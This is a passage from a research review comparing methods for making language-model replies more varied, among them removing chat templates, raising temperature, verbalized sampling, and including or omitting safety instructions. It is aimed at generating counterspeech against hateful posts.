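Six of the nine tasks were writing a sentence from given words, answering two kinds of question and continuing three kinds of story. In these tasks, each model wrote ten responses to each of 512 prompts, and the researchers measured the average cosine distance between responses to the same prompt. For the other three tasks, each model wrote 1,024 news items, travel recommendations or book recommendations. GPT-4o labelled the topic, place or title in each, and the researchers calculated the entropy of the labels.

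The bare request produced more variety in 41 of the 45 combinations of model and task. The table shows the cosine distances for ROCStory, a collection of very short stories, and the average for all six tasks scored this way.

| Model | ROCStory, template | ROCStory, bare | Six tasks, template | Six tasks, bare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.31 |
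| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.50 |

In the four exceptions, the template increased variety by about 10% or less. Llama 3 8B wrote more varied sentences from given words, Tulu gave more varied travel recommendations, and Qwen2.5 gave more varied news and book recommendations.

Tulu, which was trained with SFT but not preference optimisation, was the most varied model in either format, and its variety increased the least when the template was removed. Qwen2.5's variety increased the most, but its template also included a system message (a standing instruction placed before the user's request) that described the model as a helpful assistant. Removing the template removed that message too, so the loss of the role markers may not account for the whole increase.

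To find out which part of the template mattered, the researchers tried four formats on three of the models and three tasks:

- **Full template:** the model's usual role markers and special tokens.
- **Fake template:** the same layout, with meaningless strings in place of the special tokens.
- **Plain labels:** only the words "user" and "assistant".
- **Bare request:** no structure at all.

The fake template restored little variety. Plain labels restored more, but the bare request clearly produced the most varied replies. Text that merely looks like a chat can therefore bring out the assistant's usual manner, even without the special tokens.

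The narrowing begins early in the response. Yun and colleagues measured the entropy of the next-token probabilities over the first 50 tokens of responses to 128 requests. Entropy was lower with the template, so fewer openings were likely. This could matter a lot in counterspeech, because a reply that opens with "I understand" is more likely to continue in a conciliatory tone.

### What dropping the template costs

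A model trained with a template may stop behaving like an assistant when the template is removed. It might continue writing the request instead of answering it, and that text would count as variety. The main test did not check for this, but a second experiment helps separate useful variety from broken answers.

The researchers fine-tuned a small base model, Llama 3.2 3B, on a public collection of SFT examples. They trained it with or without the template, then tested it with or without the template. The last two columns give scores on IFEval, which tests instruction following, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

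| Training | Request | Six tasks | ROCStory | IFEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template | Template | 0.42 | 0.36 | 31% | 39% |
| Template | Bare | 0.52 | 0.47 | 16% | 24% |
| Bare | Bare | 0.51 | 0.40 | 31% | 44% |
| Template, with one-third unformatted text | Template | 0.43 | 0.38 | 32% | 40% |

Dropping the template only at request time halved the score for following instructions, to slightly below the base model's 18%. But the model trained and prompted without a template followed instructions as well as the one trained with it, and its replies were much more varied on average. The loss of quality therefore comes mainly from the mismatch between training and use. Neither mixing unformatted text into the training data nor switching between several chat templates helped much.

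Stories are a partial exception. On the two short-story tasks, the model trained and tested without a template was only 4% to 9% more varied than the template version, while the mismatched model was 21% to 30% more varied. Much of the gain in the first experiment, where Llama 3 8B's variety on ROCStory doubled, may have come from the mismatch. For travel and book recommendations, however, the mismatched model's replies were less varied than they were with the template.

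Another test of quality used 805 questions from AlpacaEval, a collection of general requests. Each model wrote up to 32 answers per question, and a reward model picked the best. The template did better than the mismatched bare request at every number of answers, but the model trained without a template did better still. These results come from one small model after SFT alone, so they do not show how much of the variety would remain after preference optimisation.

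People who use commercial assistants usually cannot remove the template, but they can ask for variety. Telling a 3-billion-parameter Llama assistant to be creative closed 50% and 69% of the gap in variety between the template and the bare request on the two question-answering tasks, but only 9% to 18% on the three story tasks. The instruction made travel recommendations more varied than the bare request did, but book recommendations became much less varied, with entropy falling from 2.15 to 0.95.

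### Why a higher temperature helps little

Yun and colleagues found that raising the temperature increased variety, but less with the template than without it. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains why temperature is a poor remedy in general. The study examined 14 models and found two problems with their next-token probabilities.

A model assigns nearly all the probability for the next token to a few candidates and spreads the rest over a long tail of good and bad choices. Raising the temperature moves probability into the tail, where the bad tokens can be so numerous that together they gain the most.

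Suppose a model's most likely opening word for a reply is 1,000 times as likely as each of 20 other good openings, and 100 million times as likely as each of 50,000 nonsensical ones.

| Temperature | Favourite opening | Other good openings | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.0% | 2.0% | 0.05% |
| 1.5 | 70% | 14% | 16% |
| 2 | 15% | 10% | 75% |

At a temperature of 1.5, the other good openings become seven times as common, but nonsense openings outnumber them. At 2, most replies start with nonsense and the share of other good openings has begun to fall.

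Software can reduce this problem by discarding unlikely tokens before it draws one. The second problem is that some bad tokens rank above good ones. Banayeeanzade and colleagues added different candidate tokens to an unfinished answer, let the model complete each version and had another model judge the results. Good and bad tokens were mixed in the ranking, so any cutoff either discarded good ones or kept bad ones.

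Another experiment tested what would happen if software could tell acceptable candidates from unacceptable ones. For the first two tokens, the software drew only from candidates the judge had accepted, and after that it sampled normally. The average distance between answers was 0.40, compared with 0.25 to 0.33 for standard methods at their best settings. Results varied widely between prompts, so the size of the gain is uncertain, but ordinary sampling evidently missed good alternatives.

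The losses also multiply over the length of a text. If a cutoff keeps 80% of the good continuations at each of ten points where the text could branch, only 11% of the good texts remain possible. After 20 such points, about 1% remain. Larger models were only slightly better at ranking good tokens above bad ones, so scale alone is unlikely to solve the problem.

### Describing a mix of answers and producing one

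Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found a more extreme form of the problem. They told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30%, then made 200 separate calls at a temperature of 1. The model answered A every time. On seven such targets, including one with five equally likely options, a single answer made up more than 94% of the replies.

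When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, GPT-4o chose 42 in 78% of calls. When told not to pick 42, it chose 37 in 52% of calls. Stock character names were similarly replaced by other stock names.

Temperature could not fix this because the model's raw scores for the top two options were too far apart, differing by more than 14 points on some targets. At a temperature of 1, a gap of 14 makes the first option 1.2 million times as likely as the second. At 2, the highest setting available, the first option is still 1,100 times as likely. A 70–30 split would need a temperature of about 17.

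However, the same model could describe the distribution that its separate answers failed to match. The researchers measured error by total variation distance, which is 0 when two distributions match and 1 when they do not overlap. On five tasks, GPT-4o's average error was 0.52 when it gave one answer per call. Asking it to reason step by step or showing it examples changed little. Asking it to list sample answers, or to state the probability of each option, cut the error to 0.03.

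The prompt in this test had already stated the proportions, so the model only had to repeat them. A test on 100 US opinion-survey questions is more convincing because GPT-4o had to estimate the split in public opinion itself. Its error was 0.22 when it described the split in a single call and 0.46 when it answered once as each of 100 different people. When calls were repeated 50 times, the model gave the same answer every time for 57% of the combinations of person and question.

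Varying the phrasing, the order of the options and the position of the personal description between calls gave a smaller improvement, reducing the error from 0.46 to 0.36. On open-ended survey questions, rewording alone raised the entropy of four other models' answers by 0.98 nats, equivalent to about 2.7 times as many equally common answers. Changes to spacing and punctuation had almost no effect. A counterspeech tool could reword its instructions in the same way at no extra cost, though Jang and colleagues did not test longer replies.

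GPT-4o dates from 2024, but five other families of assistants also favoured particular numbers, and the pattern persists in at least one newer model. Banayeeanzade and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 repeatedly answered "Valparaíso, Chile" when asked to name a random city.

### Verbalized sampling

The prompting method that Zhang and colleagues proposed in October 2025 uses this ability to describe a mix. The user asks the model for several replies, usually five, with an estimated probability for each. Software or the user then picks one, either with equal chances or in proportion to the stated probabilities. The prompt can also ask only for replies with a probability below a threshold such as 0.10, which pushes the model towards unusual ones.

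The method follows from the theory of typicality bias, which holds that training pushes a model towards the most typical response to any request. For "Tell me a joke about coffee", that response is one stock joke, but for a request for several jokes with probabilities, it should be a varied set, ideally one that reflects the mix in the base model's training text. As evidence, the researchers asked Claude 4 Sonnet to name US states with probabilities. Its average probabilities closely matched how often each state appeared in a large collection of training text.

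The tests covered ten models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. With this method, semantic diversity in poems, stories and jokes was 1.6 to 2.1 times as high as with a direct request. Each model wrote 30 responses per prompt, five in each of six calls. A model can avoid repeating itself within a call, but only 60 of the 435 pairs of responses come from the same call, so this alone is unlikely to explain the gain.

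People noticed the difference too. Thirty raters per task judged pairs of texts on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | One text per request | Plain list of texts | Verbalized sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

A plain list without probabilities achieved 93% of the gain for jokes, 35% for poems and only 6% for stories. Counterspeech replies are closer to jokes in length, so a plain list might be enough for them, but length may not explain the difference.

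According to an automated judge, the basic version of the method lowered writing quality more in smaller models than in larger ones. A version that asked the model to reason first could improve larger models' writing. Larger models also gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as smaller ones, which is encouraging for newer assistants.

The researchers also compared verbalized sampling with a base model, using poems by the 70-billion-parameter versions of Tulu 3. The base model's diversity score was 45.4%. With a direct request, the score fell to 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO. With verbalized sampling, it stayed at around 30% throughout. After DPO, verbalized sampling reached 66.8% of the base model's score, compared with 23.8% for a direct request, and recovered a little over half of the lost diversity. This result covers one family of models and one kind of writing.

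### Later tests of the method

Later work supports asking for several answers but raises doubts about asking for their probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) used simple questions with many correct answers to compare verbalized sampling with a plain request to generate them all. When models could give up to 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possible answers with the plain request and 77.6% with the original verbalized sampling prompt. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 89.3%.

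The position of the instruction seems to explain much of GPT-4o's drop. The original prompt puts the instruction in the system message, where GPT-4o covered only 76.3% even without the request for probabilities. Jang and colleagues likewise found that a list of examples worked as well as stated probabilities. The human ratings of poems and stories remain the best evidence that the probabilities add a benefit.

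Verbalized sampling also doesn't bring out all the variety a model could produce. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) tested a technique that restores some of a post-trained model's layers to their earlier weights. With the same verbalized sampling prompt for every model, the restored models gave the most varied answers to open-ended questions in all three model families, and their answers remained accurate.

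*Gacha Decoding* (2026) describes another way to vary the request, in which the model first samples a plan at a raised temperature of 1.2, then writes the response from that plan in a separate call at the default temperature. For counterspeech, the plan would probably have to specify an argument as well as a strategy, because naming a strategy made GPT-3.5's replies hardly more varied in Lin and colleagues' study.

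None of these tests of verbalized sampling included counterspeech. The closest is a simulation in which models played people being persuaded to donate to Save the Children. With verbalized sampling, the simulated donors wrote more varied replies and gave amounts closer to what real participants gave. Their replies were still harder to read than people's.

The method would be easy to try on a counterspeech dataset. For each hateful comment, a model could write five replies with a probability for each, and software could pick one at random. Researchers could compare the chosen replies with direct replies, replies from a plain list and human replies. Raters would need to check the chosen replies for insults and false claims, since asking for unlikely replies could produce both. Zhang and colleagues report no loss of factual accuracy or safety in their tests, but those tests did not involve answering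 abuse.

### Counterspeech with and without a safety instruction

A safety instruction in the request can also shape the reply. In *Is Safer Better?*, Bonaldi, Damo and colleagues (2024) had Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 answer hateful messages with and without such an instruction. They chose this 2023 model because, as far as they knew, it had no safety training, so they could switch its "guardrails" on and off with a system message. The message begins "Always assist with care, respect, and truth" and tells the model to avoid harmful or negative content.

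The 227 messages came from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, and each contained an argument with at least one premise and a conclusion. The model received a tidied version of the argument and had to answer in no more than two sentences. It either answered the whole message or focused on one part: the hateful claims, the weakest point or the implied stereotype. Seventeen graduate-level volunteers gave 285 sets of ratings from 1 to 5.

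| Measure | With safety instruction | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Cogency, all replies | 3.04 | 3.38 |
| Cogency, replies to the whole message | 2.78 | 3.53 |
| Automated safety score (maximum 1) | 0.989 | 0.985 |
| Repetition rate (lower is more varied) | 6.9 | 6.8 |

Cogency here means the number and soundness of the reasons a reply gives. The overall difference was statistically significant (p = 0.017), as was the larger difference for replies to the whole message (p = 0.014). The overall result would narrowly miss significance after a standard correction for the four qualities volunteers rated. But cogency was the quality the researchers had set out to test, which makes the result more credible.

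The replies generated without the instruction were also more direct. In one example, two replies answer a post that calls Black people uncivilised. The reply generated with the instruction calls the statement "harmful and unethical" and ends with an appeal for a more just society. The one generated without it disputes the claim, arguing that civilisation depends on culture and cooperation.

Perceived safety barely differed between the two settings. Volunteers rated replies for "suitableness", which combines politeness, avoiding attacks on the poster and defending the targeted group. Every combination of setting and focus averaged between 4.48 and 4.78. These scores were so close to the maximum that the instruction had little room to make replies more polite.

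These results suggest that the polite tone and the vague content have partly different causes. The safety instruction made replies vaguer, but they were already polite without it. Without the instruction, the model gave unsafe answers to 64 of 113 prompts designed to provoke them, so it was not harmless by default. Its politeness in counterspeech probably came from the request for counterspeech, its ordinary instruction training, or both. The experiment cannot separate these causes because every prompt used the word "counterspeech".

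The instruction explains much less of the repetition. Phrases such as "it is crucial to" and "we should strive to" were more common with it, but 41% of them appeared in replies written without it. The overall repetition rate hardly differed between the two conditions. Removing a safety instruction may therefore give a reply more substance without making a large set of replies much more varied.

Readers may not notice the repetition. Replies aimed at the implied stereotype received the highest ratings for cogency, informativeness and suitableness, yet they were also the most repetitive, with a repetition rate of 8.5. Bonaldi and colleagues point out that each volunteer saw only a few replies of each kind, while the repetition is visible only across many replies.

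The experiment does not show the effects of safety training. In most current assistants, developers train caution into the weights, so deleting a system message would not remove it.

### Can prompting repair the loss?

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the collapse in diversity "cannot be addressed at inference time alone", meaning without retraining the model. The gains from bare requests and verbalized sampling don't necessarily contradict this, because the studies changed different things.

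| Study | Change | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karouzos and colleagues | Switched off written reasoning | Distance between 16 answers | Little recovery on contested topics |
| Yun and colleagues | Removed the chat template | Distance between ten answers, or entropy of topics | More variety in 41 of 45 comparisons |
| Zhang and colleagues | Asked for five answers with probabilities | Distance between 30 answers | About two-thirds of the base model's level on poems |
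| Jang and colleagues | Reworded the request between calls | Match with survey results | Error cut by 21% |

The model still gave one answer to an ordinary request with its written reasoning switched off. Karouzos and colleagues did not try lists of answers, bare requests or verbalized sampling, so their results do not rule out that these methods could make its answers more varied.

Their broader point, that training stores the narrowness in the model's weights, is compatible with the gains from prompting. The weights determine how likely each reply is for a particular request, so a model's replies can be narrow for the usual form of request and more varied for another.

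The Tulu results suggest that verbalized sampling avoids the loss of diversity from DPO but not all of the loss from SFT. With verbalized sampling, diversity was about the same after DPO as after SFT, while with a direct request it fell by half. But even with verbalized sampling, diversity after SFT was about a third below the base model's level. If the same holds for Olmo 3, verbalized sampling would help the Think model less, because that model lost most of its variety during SFT. Researchers could check this with the published versions of the model.

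Reaching the base model's level of diversity would not necessarily bring back the same replies, since two very different sets of replies can have the same average distance between them. Some of a base model's variety may also come from replies that are themselves hateful, so a better target for counterspeech is the variety among acceptable human replies to the same comment.
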